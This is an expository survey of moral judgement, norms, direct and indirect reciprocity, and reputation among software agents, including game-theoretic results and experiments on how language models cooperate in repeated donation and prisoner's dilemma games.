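Agents learn about one another a piece at a time, so their moral models are incomplete even when they contain no errors. Costa argues that agent A's incomplete model of agent B also fits other agents that are morally similar to B, which makes it a model of a class of agents. When A judges B, A assumes that B fits the class, so in Costa's view every moral judgement is to some degree a prejudice.

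That seems too strong. To blame B for refusing on Friday, A needs to know about the refusal and the norm, and it doesn't matter how many other agents resemble B in other ways. The argument works better for judgements of character, such as "B is unreliable", which go beyond what A has observed.

Costa also gives a narrower definition of prejudice, which is more useful to a designer. An agent may record, for each group in its model, the conduct it considers typical of the group's members. The agent is prejudiced when it judges an individual by that typical conduct instead of by what the individual did. Suppose three other agents with the same owner as B have failed to repay A, and A has recorded non-payment as typical of that owner's agents. If B repays its debt and A blames it anyway, A is judging B by the group's conduct. An auditor could detect this by checking whether B did what A cites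 as the reason for blame.

A model of a group is still useful. Costa considers moral models necessary for the minimum mutual understanding that any social group needs, and in an open society A often has to deal with newcomers about which it knows nothing except their group. A can use the record of an owner's other agents to decide how much to risk on a newcomer without blaming the newcomer for what those agents did.

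### When both agents claim to be right

A and B may also disagree about the norms. Suppose B's owner has given it the norm "accept no outside work during an urgent job". A's norm obliges B to serve A on Friday, but B's norm forbids it. Costa calls this a moral conflict. A blames B for refusing, and B, which can judge itself, praises its own refusal.

Both judgements can be correct as long as each is relative to the agent that made it, since refusing was wrong by A's norms and right by B's. They contradict each other when each agent puts itself in the place of the external observer and presents its own view as the objective truth. A then asserts without qualification that the refusal was wrong, and B asserts that it was not. Costa calls this an objective moral contradiction, and at least one agent must be mistaken.

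Some disagreements between agents are easier to resolve than others. If A and B disagree about whether B was busy, B's computer logs may settle the matter. If they disagree about whether an owner's urgent job outranks a debt, even a complete record of events would not help. Costa's external observer doesn't resolve this either because, as Costa acknowledges, even the observer's description depends on a point of view. Costa calls for a "moral design" that would build support for handling such contradictions into the society's architecture, but gives no procedure for resolving them. Costa expects the need to be greatest where an agent society mediates between human groups.

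Agents can avoid some disagreements about conduct by explaining themselves. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) describes agents that decide whether a phone should ring. Alice's agent lets her phone ring during a meeting because the call is urgent and from a relative. Bob's agent knows only that people should ignore calls in meetings and should answer urgent ones. If Alice's agent gives no explanation, Bob's assumes that only the norm about meetings applied and sanctions Alice. If Alice's agent states the norms it followed, Bob's evaluates them before deciding whether to accept the explanation.

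In the same way, B could tell A on Friday about its urgent job and its owner's norm. That would fill two gaps in A's moral model, and A might withdraw its blame. But an agent that can escape blame by giving a reason has an incentive to invent one, so A would need some way to check what B says.

### Respect for a superior and respect between equals

So far, the norm that members must return a service has applied to both A and B. Whether it applies to both depends on how they regard each other. Piaget studied this in his book on children's moral judgement, *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant*. According to the Centre Jean Piaget's page on the book (2024), he explained moral judgement by distinguishing unilateral respect, which involves coercion, from mutual respect, which develops between peers through cooperation.

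Costa's formal version of the theory extends this distinction from children to exchanges between agents in general. The kind of respect between the participants determines which of two "interactional moralities" regulates their exchange:

- In a heteronomous morality, one participant respects the other as a superior. A norm has authority because of who issued it.
- In an autonomous morality, respect is symmetric, so that if A respects B as an equal, B respects A as an equal. Neither can bind the other just by giving an order.

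Suppose B coordinates a project and A accepts B as its superior. If, under B's rules, A must clean whatever data it receives and B owes nothing in return, B breaches no norm by refusing to return the service. If A and B are equals, both have a duty to return services, and either may blame the other for failing to do so. Whether two agents are equals depends on the activity. Children of the same age may regard each other as equals because they are equally capable of playing a certain game, and two agents could likewise be equals in trading data but not in running a project.

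An exchange is unstable if the parties disagree about which morality applies. Suppose A thinks the two are equals, but B thinks it is A's superior. When A asks B for a service, B considers the request itself improper. A blames B for refusing, and B blames A for asking. Settling this debt would not help, because the same dispute would return with the next request. Eventually the agents have to stop dealing with each other or change the morality that regulates their exchange. Costa therefore holds that morality can regulate an exchange in the long term only if the parties agree about their relative standing.

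An agent that accepts another as its superior may keep working at a loss, like the newcomer in Rodrigues and Luck's example. The theory doesn't predict how long a disputed exchange will last. Some of Costa's reasoning rules express only tendencies and have no probabilities attached.

### Deciding whether conduct complies with a norm

A's judgement of B depended on step 2, in which A decided that refusing did not comply with the norm. Costa's notation has a symbol for compliance, *cmpl*, but Costa says in a footnote that it is left formally undefined. Until it is defined, agents can't use the rest of the formalism to determine whom to praise or blame.

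Compliance is hard to define. If a norm permits agents to refuse work at night, and "complying" means doing what the norm describes, then an agent that works at night has failed to comply with a permission and anyone may blame it, which is absurd. A simple definition would also count an agent as breaching the norm about returning services if it reorganised its own files on a day when nobody had asked it for anything, because that isn't returning a service. A workable definition would have to treat obligations, prohibitions and permissions differently, and specify when a norm applies and by what deadline an agent must act. Costa allows additional terms in the propositions, so a designer could add conditions and deadlines without abandoning the framework.

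Language models offer a way to apply norms without defining them formally. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a language model receives a list of norms and an agent's recent actions, and returns 1 for a clear violation or 0 for none. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests whether models that take text and images can recognise when somebody has followed or broken a norm. Its longer-term aim is for robots and other software agents to use such models instead of a separate rule for every social situation.

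A language model can apply "return a service when asked" to a case its designers never described, but it can't make up for missing facts. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* instructs the judge to consider only the stated norms and actions, without assumptions about the wider context. Given only B's refusal, such a judge would not know about the urgent job. Language models also add a source of disagreement to those Costa describes, because A and B could share every fact and norm and still reach opposite verdicts if their models interpret the norm differently.

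### From blame to a change in conduct

When A blames B, Costa's rules update only A's moral model. B still has its clean data set and may not know that A has blamed it. In terms of payoffs, B remains better off for having refused. Blame can regulate exchange only if it affects what agents do afterwards.

Some researchers have made that connection explicit. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, criticise earlier work for focusing on an agent's own decisions and neglecting its interactions with others. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* presents a model in which each agent judges the others' behaviour, forms an image of how ethical each of them is, and uses these images to guide its cooperation. The model separates a theory of the good, which covers values and moral rules, from a theory of the right, which covers how to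 assess behaviour against them. Costa's undefined *cmpl* covers part of what a theory of the right would have to specify.

Da Rocha Costa's papers contain little experimental evidence, and other researchers have seldom cited them. The 2017 paper relies on the fable of the box and the analysis of schools. Da Rocha Costa describes these examples as schematic and defers a formal semantics, which would specify how the model's structures change over time. The papers do offer a precise vocabulary that lets a designer distinguish, for example, a mistake about the facts from a conflict of norms, or an unfair judgement from an unfair rule. These problems call for different remedies.

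Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, reports an experiment in which simulated agents learn from experience how to act. In an environment called BridgeWorld, they must balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper. Neural networks give each agent its virtues, or lasting dispositions to act in certain ways. After an action, the agent adjusts these dispositions according to whether the action raised or lowered its *eudaimonia* (Greek for "flourishing"), which serves as a reward. The agents learned to deal with the cooperation problem.

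The designer decides in advance what counts as flourishing, and that choice largely determines whether blame changes an agent's conduct. An agent whose owner rewards it only for profit would have no reason to change when others blamed it, unless the blame also lost it business.

Stenseke also describes a proposal by Govindarajulu and colleagues that defines praise without norms. In their model, an agent finds an action praiseworthy if it responds with pleasure, which depends on whether the action had a desired result. An agent whose actions repeatedly produce this response becomes an exemplar for others to imitate. This avoids having to define compliance, but it lets A praise B for a lucky accident, or for cheating a third agent, as long as A likes the result. Stenseke adds that agents may disagree about who deserves imitation, and that an imitator can only be as virtuous as its exemplar.

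Language-model agents sometimes express blame without any formal judgement rules. *MoltNet* (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network for AI agents that is divided into communities called submolts. An automated analysis sorted posts from 189 submolts into 861 clusters and classed 406 of the clusters as showing a community norm. Of the 189 submolts, 130 had at least one such cluster. When posts violated these norms, other agents objected in words.

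The norms on MoltBook were recurring patterns in how agents wrote their posts, so many of them are closer to conventions than to rules about paying debts. An agent also risks almost nothing by objecting to a badly formatted post, whereas an agent that blames an exchange partner may lose that partner's services. The objections on MoltBook are therefore weak evidence that agents would speak up when they had something to lose.

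## Repaying a partner directly

Direct reciprocity means helping a partner because that partner has helped you or will meet you again. If B refuses to return A's service, A's blame alone does B no harm, but A can refuse B the next service. The best-known rule for direct reciprocity is tit for tat, in which an agent gives in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The agent only has to remember that move, so it can follow the rule without a ledger of debts or a moral model.

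### How likely the next meeting has to be

Suppose A and B play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance *w* of another. They can then expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds in all. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the general payoffs when tit for tat meets permanent defection, meaning an agent that always withholds. In the donation game, the agent named on the left gets:

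| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) | −*c* |
| **Always withholds** | *b* | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players give in every round. An agent that always withholds gets one service from a tit-for-tat partner and nothing after that. Tit for tat therefore holds its own if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − *bw*, which simplifies to

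*w* ≥ *c*/*b*

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is a 1/3 chance of another round. At this threshold, two agents that keep giving can expect to play 1.5 rounds and gain 2 each per round, for a total of 3 each. An agent that withholds gains the same amount in the first round. The same threshold applies to an agent that withholds once and then resumes giving.

Tit for tat can hold out above the threshold, but it may never get started. A lone tit-for-tat player among permanent withholders loses 1 in every match, while the withholders lose nothing with one another. It needs only a few others like it to succeed. If *w* is 0.9, each player in a tit-for-tat pair earns 20, and tit for tat does better on average than withholding once it makes up more than one eighteenth of the population.

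Cooperation breaks down if both agents know which round is last. If A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds, both do better by withholding in the tenth because nothing follows it. Giving in the ninth round then can't earn a service in the tenth, so both withhold in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* contains a proof of this for self-interested agents in the donation game. The result is the same in a match of a thousand rounds with a known end. Cooperation can hold even in a match that is likely to be short, as long as neither agent knows which round is last.

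### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner 0. With these payoffs, the threshold for *w* is 1/2. *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) reports fourteen entries. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod recalls on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that it was the simplest entry. A second tournament drew 62 entries from people who had seen the results of the first. Some had tried to improve on tit for tat, but it won again.

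Tit for tat never defects first, so it doesn't provoke other cooperative programs into retaliating. It retaliates at once, so a partner gains little by exploiting it, and it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. It can't outscore any partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has defected. It won on total score across all matches, in which programs that tried to exploit others often lowered both scores. The outcome also depended on which programs entered. In a field of programs that always cooperate, one that always defects would have scored higher.

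### What one mistake does

Tit for tat copes badly with errors. Suppose B means to give in round 3 but a fault stops the delivery. The table shows what follows if both agents play tit for tat, and if both play a rule called win-stay, lose-shift:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat: A** | give | give | give | withhold | give | withhold |
| **Tit for tat: B** | give | give | withhold (error) | give | withhold | give |
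| **Win-stay, lose-shift: A** | give | give | give | withhold | give | give |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift: B** | give | give | withhold (error) | withhold | give | give |

The tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other for the previous punishment. Each averages 1 per round instead of 2, and only another error can end the pattern. That error may either restore mutual giving or leave both players withholding. Over a match long enough to contain many errors, the average is still 1, however rare the errors are.

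Generous tit for tat sometimes gives even though the partner has just withheld, with a probability of up to 1 − *c*/*b*, here 2/3. At that rate, a partner that always withholds gets 3 in two rounds out of three, an average of 2, which is the same as it would get by cooperating. If the strategy forgave more often, the partner would get more by always withholding. After B's error, A forgives at once two times in three, and the pair loses only half a round to retaliation on average.

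An agent using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move went well and changes it otherwise. In round 4 of the table, A switches to withholding because it gave and got nothing, while B withholds again because withholding brought it a free service. Both get 0, so both switch and give in round 5. The rule is easier to exploit than tit for tat because it gives every other round to a partner that always withholds. With these payoffs, it therefore needs at least a 1/2 chance of another round, while tit for tat needs at least 1/3.

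### Why independent learners stop giving

Agents could learn such rules from reward, but two agents that learn independently often settle on withholding. Early in training, B acts more or less at random, so its moves don't depend on A's. A then earns 1 more by withholding, as in a single round, so training makes A withhold more often. The same happens to B. Once both nearly always withhold, an agent that makes an occasional gift loses 1 and gets nothing back.

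Agent A would learn to give if agent B already played tit for tat, because A would lose the next service each time it refused. But B has little reason to learn tit for tat while A withholds its services.

Each agent is learning as if the other were a fixed part of its surroundings. Opponent shaping drops that assumption, and A takes into account how its conduct will change what B learns. If A gives only after B has given, B earns more by giving, so B's training makes it give more often, which benefits A. The language model in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* showed the behavior that such training is meant to produce. It cooperated with cooperators and withheld from an agent that always withheld. To use this method, A needs some estimate of how B learns, which B's owner may not disclose. A could also use that estimate to train B into accepting a bad bargain.

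### Language models as partners

Language models don't necessarily play tit for tat, even though their training data describes it. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models in games of ten rounds. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner 0. When a programmed partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it after the first round.

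This result held under most changes of wording. Akata and colleagues varied the order and labels of the options and whether payoffs were in points, dollars or coins, and mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two versions, both with coins. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when told that the other player could make mistakes. Its harshness isn't clearly a fault, though, because a self-interested player should defect anyway in a game with a known end.

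More recent models differ enormously from one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly over ten rounds, and told them the number of rounds. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those two figures aren't strictly comparable. The larger models played only against programmed strategies, once per pairing, while the smaller ones also played one another, and the rates appear to pool ten different cooperation games. But the gap was there in the first round, before any partner had acted, when Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time and GPT-5 Nano less than 2.7%. How the models responded to a partner's last move is also more informative than the totals:

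| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Affonso classes the two Claude models as close to tit for tat and the two Gemini models as holding grudges. The difference between 4.1% and 2.8% is too small to support that distinction. Tit for tat and a permanent grudge both require defection right after the partner defects, and they differ only once the partner cooperates again. All five models are far less forgiving than generous tit for tat.

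The models differ more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 but never in round 10. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a known last round, so Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less than people do and the Claude models much more. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward reasoning to the game.

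Results for one version of a model are a poor guide to results for the next. Among the smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

If direct reciprocity explained this cooperation, agents should cooperate less when they are less likely to meet again. *CoopEval* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, reports that cooperation in repeated games hardly changed with the probability of further rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with partners shuffled between rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Among the language models, Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. With shuffled partners, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to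 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Much of the apparent reciprocity in these models may therefore be a habit of cooperating, which a partner with nothing to lose in future rounds could exploit.

Some models cooperate more when reminded of the future. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cut their cooperation sharply after a betrayal, and their games tended to end near mutual defection. Wording that stressed the long run kept their cooperation higher and steadier when the partner was generous. The same wording had little effect on a model trained only to follow instructions.

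### Strategies written in advance

A language model can also write a whole strategy before the game starts, so that its owner can inspect it. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, turned them into programs and ran matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. The cooperative and neutral strategies were mostly variants of tit for tat, and they almost always cooperated with one another.

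Willis and colleagues then gave every move a 10% chance of being reversed. When Claude's cooperative strategies played one another, their average score per round fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Two plain tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 under that much noise, so these strategies did not recover effectively from errors. The average for GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell only from 3.00 to 2.62. Claude's strategies handled noise much better when the prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, instead of a game. They scored 2.64 without noise and 2.51 with it.

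Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), using three prompt styles for each. In simulated populations of twelve agents, those with higher scores were more likely to be copied. When populations started with equal numbers of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Noise raised the share for every combination, to between 14% and 40%.

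The prompts assigned the attitudes, so these figures show which attitude scores more points, not which one a model would choose. GPT-5.4 Mini looks very cooperative by this measure partly because it wrote poor aggressive strategies, which averaged about 1.1 points per round with the basic prompt, compared with 2.3 for its cooperative ones.

Prompting also changed which attitude succeeded. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12% of noiseless runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6's first-draft strategies, and in 59% after the model had criticised and rewritten them. An owner who asks only for a better strategy may therefore make aggression more viable.

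Wording also matters when models choose move by move. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) finds that describing a ten-round game in moral terms raised cooperation compared with neutral or risk-related wording. Changing how the prompt presented past rounds shifted cooperation by less than 10 percentage points in most cases. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. Affonso planned to vary the story around the games but did not do so at scale, so the differences between models in that study may not hold with other wordings.

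### Partners that change their names

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts that the biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed direct reciprocity, required a high probability that the two partners would meet again. They must also recognise each other. Suppose A recognises B at each later meeting with probability *p*, and otherwise treats B as a stranger. Tit for tat always gives to strangers, so B can withhold and still receive a service whenever A fails to recognise it. The condition then becomes *wp* ≥ *c*/*b*. If *w*, the probability of meeting again, is 0.6 and *p* is 0.5, then *wp* is 0.3, below the threshold of 1/3 even though the two agents will probably meet again.

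Owners can lower *p* on purpose. B can take a service, change its name and come back as a stranger. Its owner can also run a hundred copies, each taking one service from A. Unless A knows that the copies belong together, refusing one does nothing to the other ninety-nine. An owner may also change the model an agent runs on and keep the agent's name. If B ran on GPT-4o Mini last month and runs on GPT-5 Mini now, A will recognise the name and rely on a record that no longer predicts B's conduct.

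A could protect itself by refusing every stranger that hasn't given first, but if all agents did this, no two strangers would start exchanging. In a large open society, A may also meet most partners only once. Even if it could recognise every agent, it wouldn't meet those partners again to repay a service or refuse one.

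## Reputation and gossip among strangers

Even if A and B never meet again, B's next partner, C, can respond to how B treated A, as long as C knows about it. Indirect reciprocity means helping an agent because it has helped others. It relies on reputation, which is what an agent's future partners know or believe about its past conduct.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, reduce reputation to one number. Every agent starts with an image score of 0, which rises by 1 when the agent gives and falls by 1 when it refuses. An agent's strategy is a threshold *k*, the lowest score at which it will give to a partner. Strategies range from giving to everyone, when *k* is very low, to giving to nobody, when *k* is very high.

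In one simulation, 100 agents started with random thresholds. Each act of giving took 0.1 from the giver's payoff and added 1 to the recipient's. Each agent had an average of 2.5 interactions per generation and almost never met the same partner twice. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations every agent had a threshold of 0, so all of them gave to newcomers and to any partner that had given at least as often as it had refused.

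The condition for this to work resembles the one for direct reciprocity. Suppose agents take turns at giving and receiving, and a donor refuses a partner only if it knows that the partner refused last time. By refusing, A saves *c* now. The next donor knows about the refusal with probability *q*, and A then loses a service worth *b*. Giving is better if *qb* > *c*, or

*q* > *c*/*b*

Nowak and Sigmund derive the same condition from their model, with the chance of knowing a partner's record replacing the chance of meeting again. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a donor must have more than a 1/3 chance of knowing its partner's record.

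Image scoring wrongly penalizes an agent for refusing a known defector. Suppose B has refused C, and A now refuses B. A's score falls by 1, just as it would if A had refused an honest partner. If that takes A's score below 0, agents with a threshold of 0 will refuse A. A has saved 1 by refusing B but may lose 3 at the next meeting, so it would do better to serve B and let other agents refuse B instead.

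Agents that give to everyone never run this risk. When Nowak and Sigmund let strategies occasionally change at random, their populations cycled endlessly. Agents that gave to everyone replaced discriminating agents by chance, defectors then exploited these givers, and discriminating agents later displaced the defectors.

Mistakes cause a similar problem. If a fault stops A from delivering a service, A's next partner refuses to help A. That refusal lowers the partner's own score, so refusals can spread. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work found that image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation once agents make such errors.

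### Standing and the leading eight

The remedy is to take into account whom A refused. Image scoring is a first-order norm, because only the donor's act counts. Under a second-order norm, the recipient's reputation counts too, and under a third-order norm, so does the donor's previous reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined norms of this kind that label every agent good or bad, and identified eight that sustain cooperation, known as the leading eight. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets them out in full. If everyone follows one of these norms and errors are rare, nearly everyone cooperates, and no rare alternative strategy does better.

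The eight norms agree on most cases:

| Donor is | Recipient is | Donor should | Donor's reputation if it gives | Donor's reputation if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | give | good | bad |
| bad | good | give | good | bad |
| good | bad | withhold | depends on the norm | good |
| bad | bad | depends on the norm | depends on the norm | depends on the norm |

A can now refuse B and remain good. B can recover, because a bad agent becomes good again by serving a good one. The norms differ only when the recipient is bad:

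| Norm | Good donor gives to bad recipient | Bad donor facing bad recipient should | If it gives | If it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | good | give | good | bad |
| Consistent standing | bad | give | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | withhold | good | good |
| Fourth (unnamed) | good | withhold | bad | good |
| Fifth (unnamed) | bad | withhold | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | withhold | bad | good |
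| Staying | good | withhold | bad | bad |
| Judging | bad | withhold | bad | bad |

Agents that give to everyone no longer have an advantage. Under four of the norms, including stern judging, a good agent that serves a bad one becomes bad. Under the other four it stays good, but it gives up something it could have kept without harming its reputation.

Glynatsi and colleagues also show how much labelling error cooperation can withstand under these norms. Under simple standing and stern judging, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit *b* in the long run. If an agent gets the wrong label with probability *μ*, giving to a good partner raises its chance of a good label from *μ* to 1 − *μ*. Giving is therefore worthwhile if (1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*, where *c* is the cost of giving. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, cooperation survives as long as fewer than one label in three is wrong.

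Groups need a stricter rule, because a contribution to a common pool benefits good and bad members alike. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for stable norms in three-player public goods games. The 128 most robust norms all require agents to contribute when both partners are good, and a good agent to withhold when exactly one partner is bad. Withholding protects the group from free-riders, but it also hurts the good partner. They also tested the norms implicit in language models' answers. With more social information, the models shifted towards withholding as a punishment, but they did not follow the whole rule.

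### When observers disagree

The leading eight assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each agent, even when that opinion is wrong. But agents built by different owners may each keep their own records. Hilbe and colleagues studied this case in 2018, in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*.

Under stern judging, one misread service can lead to disagreements about three agents. Suppose D mistakes one of B's services for a refusal. D now thinks B is bad, while everyone else thinks B is good. When D refuses B, D considers the refusal justified, but the others see it as unprovoked and label D bad. A then refuses D and stays good in the others' eyes, but D, which considers itself good, labels A bad.

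*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how early disagreements multiply because they affect how observers interpret later acts. This makes the leading eight norms less effective at sustaining cooperation. Image scoring doesn't spread disagreement this way because it doesn't use the recipient's reputation, but it still punishes justified refusals.

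*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes graded reputation scores instead of the two labels "good" and "bad", so that one misread act shifts an opinion slightly rather than reversing it. Agents can also reduce disagreement by sharing what they know.

### Language models that inherit strategies

In the models described so far, researchers supplied the rules by which agents judged each other. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would develop their own. Twelve agents running on the same language model each started with 10 units and played 12 rounds. A donor could give any amount, and the recipient received double. No two agents met twice, and none knew how many rounds there would be.

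The donor saw what its partner had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This let it distinguish, to some extent, a justified refusal from an unprovoked one. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten-generation experiment five times for each model.

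Average final resources rose across generations only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They declined slightly in every GPT-4o run, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved and then collapsed. One first-generation Claude strategy started by giving 40%, and one from the tenth generation started by giving 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies started by giving 20% and 6%.

The Claude runs also differed from one another. First-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the two runs that failed to establish cooperation, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity. The figures fit this explanation, but five runs are too few to locate a threshold. When donors saw only one step of history, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini.

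In a variant, a donor could spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of its partner's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%, with little effect on their resources. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, yet ended up richer than they had without the option. So few punishments can hardly have changed the outcome directly. The option may have influenced the agents' strategies, or the difference may be due to chance, since the Claude runs varied widely.

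Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object that the experimenters told the agents to maximise their units, so the outcome follows largely from the payoffs. In their view, the experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form without such a goal. This limits how far the result applies to agents with vaguer instructions. But the payoffs were the same for all three models, so they can't explain why only Claude improved.

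### When gossip can support cooperation

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents accurate records of past gifts. In an open society there may be nobody to supply such records, so agents have to rely on what others tell them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Shuhui Zhu and colleagues work out when self-interested agents could cooperate on that basis. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent could gain by departing at any point, even after another agent has departed from them. For a donation game in which no pair meets twice, they state four results:

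1. A known last round rules out cooperation, as it does in direct reciprocity, even if everyone can see every act.
2. If the game has no fixed end but only the donor and recipient see the act, the only equilibrium is for everyone to withhold, because no future partner can respond to what the donor did.
3. If the game has no fixed end and everyone sees every act, an equilibrium with cooperation exists when *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*. Here *γ* is the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later.
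4. If only the donor and recipient see the act, but the recipient publishes a message about it, the same condition is enough.

The condition comes from comparing two streams of payoffs. An agent that keeps giving pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays again, and so on:

−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²)

An agent that refuses to give gets 0 now and, once others know, 0 from then on. Giving is at least as good as refusing if *γb* ≥ *c*.

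The fourth result also requires recipients to be honest. In the proof, a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on the message it sends, so it loses nothing by either telling the truth or lying.

The strategy in that proof has the same flaw as image scoring. Agents refuse any partner that has been reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. An agent that refuses a bad partner therefore gets a bad report and would have done better to give. Agents can repair the equilibrium by ignoring refusals of partners that already had a bad report. Under the leading eight, a good donor likewise stays in good standing when it refuses a bad partner.

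### Gossip in five tones

Zhu and colleagues then tested language-model agents. Each agent has an action module and a gossip module, both of which call a language model. The action module uses the agent's own memory and a public log of messages to choose whether to give. When the agent is the recipient, its gossip module writes a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. A critical message doesn't directly reduce the donor's payoff, but may lead later partners to refuse to give to that donor.

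The prompts described each agent as self-interested and did not tell it to cooperate. But they told donors that the recipient's message might affect how others treated them later, which was a strong hint that reputation mattered.

Nine agents played 36 rounds, one pair per round, so every pair met once and each agent was the donor four times. The donor's cost was 1 and the recipient's benefit was 5. The discount factor was 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2. In most conditions the prompts described the game as endless. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the donor gave, averaged over five runs. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0.

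| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 47 | 26 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 19 |
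| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 99 | 20 |

Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, but giving rates ranged from 60% to 100% with it. When the agents knew which round was last, six models gave in at most 2% of rounds, as the theory predicts for self-interested agents.

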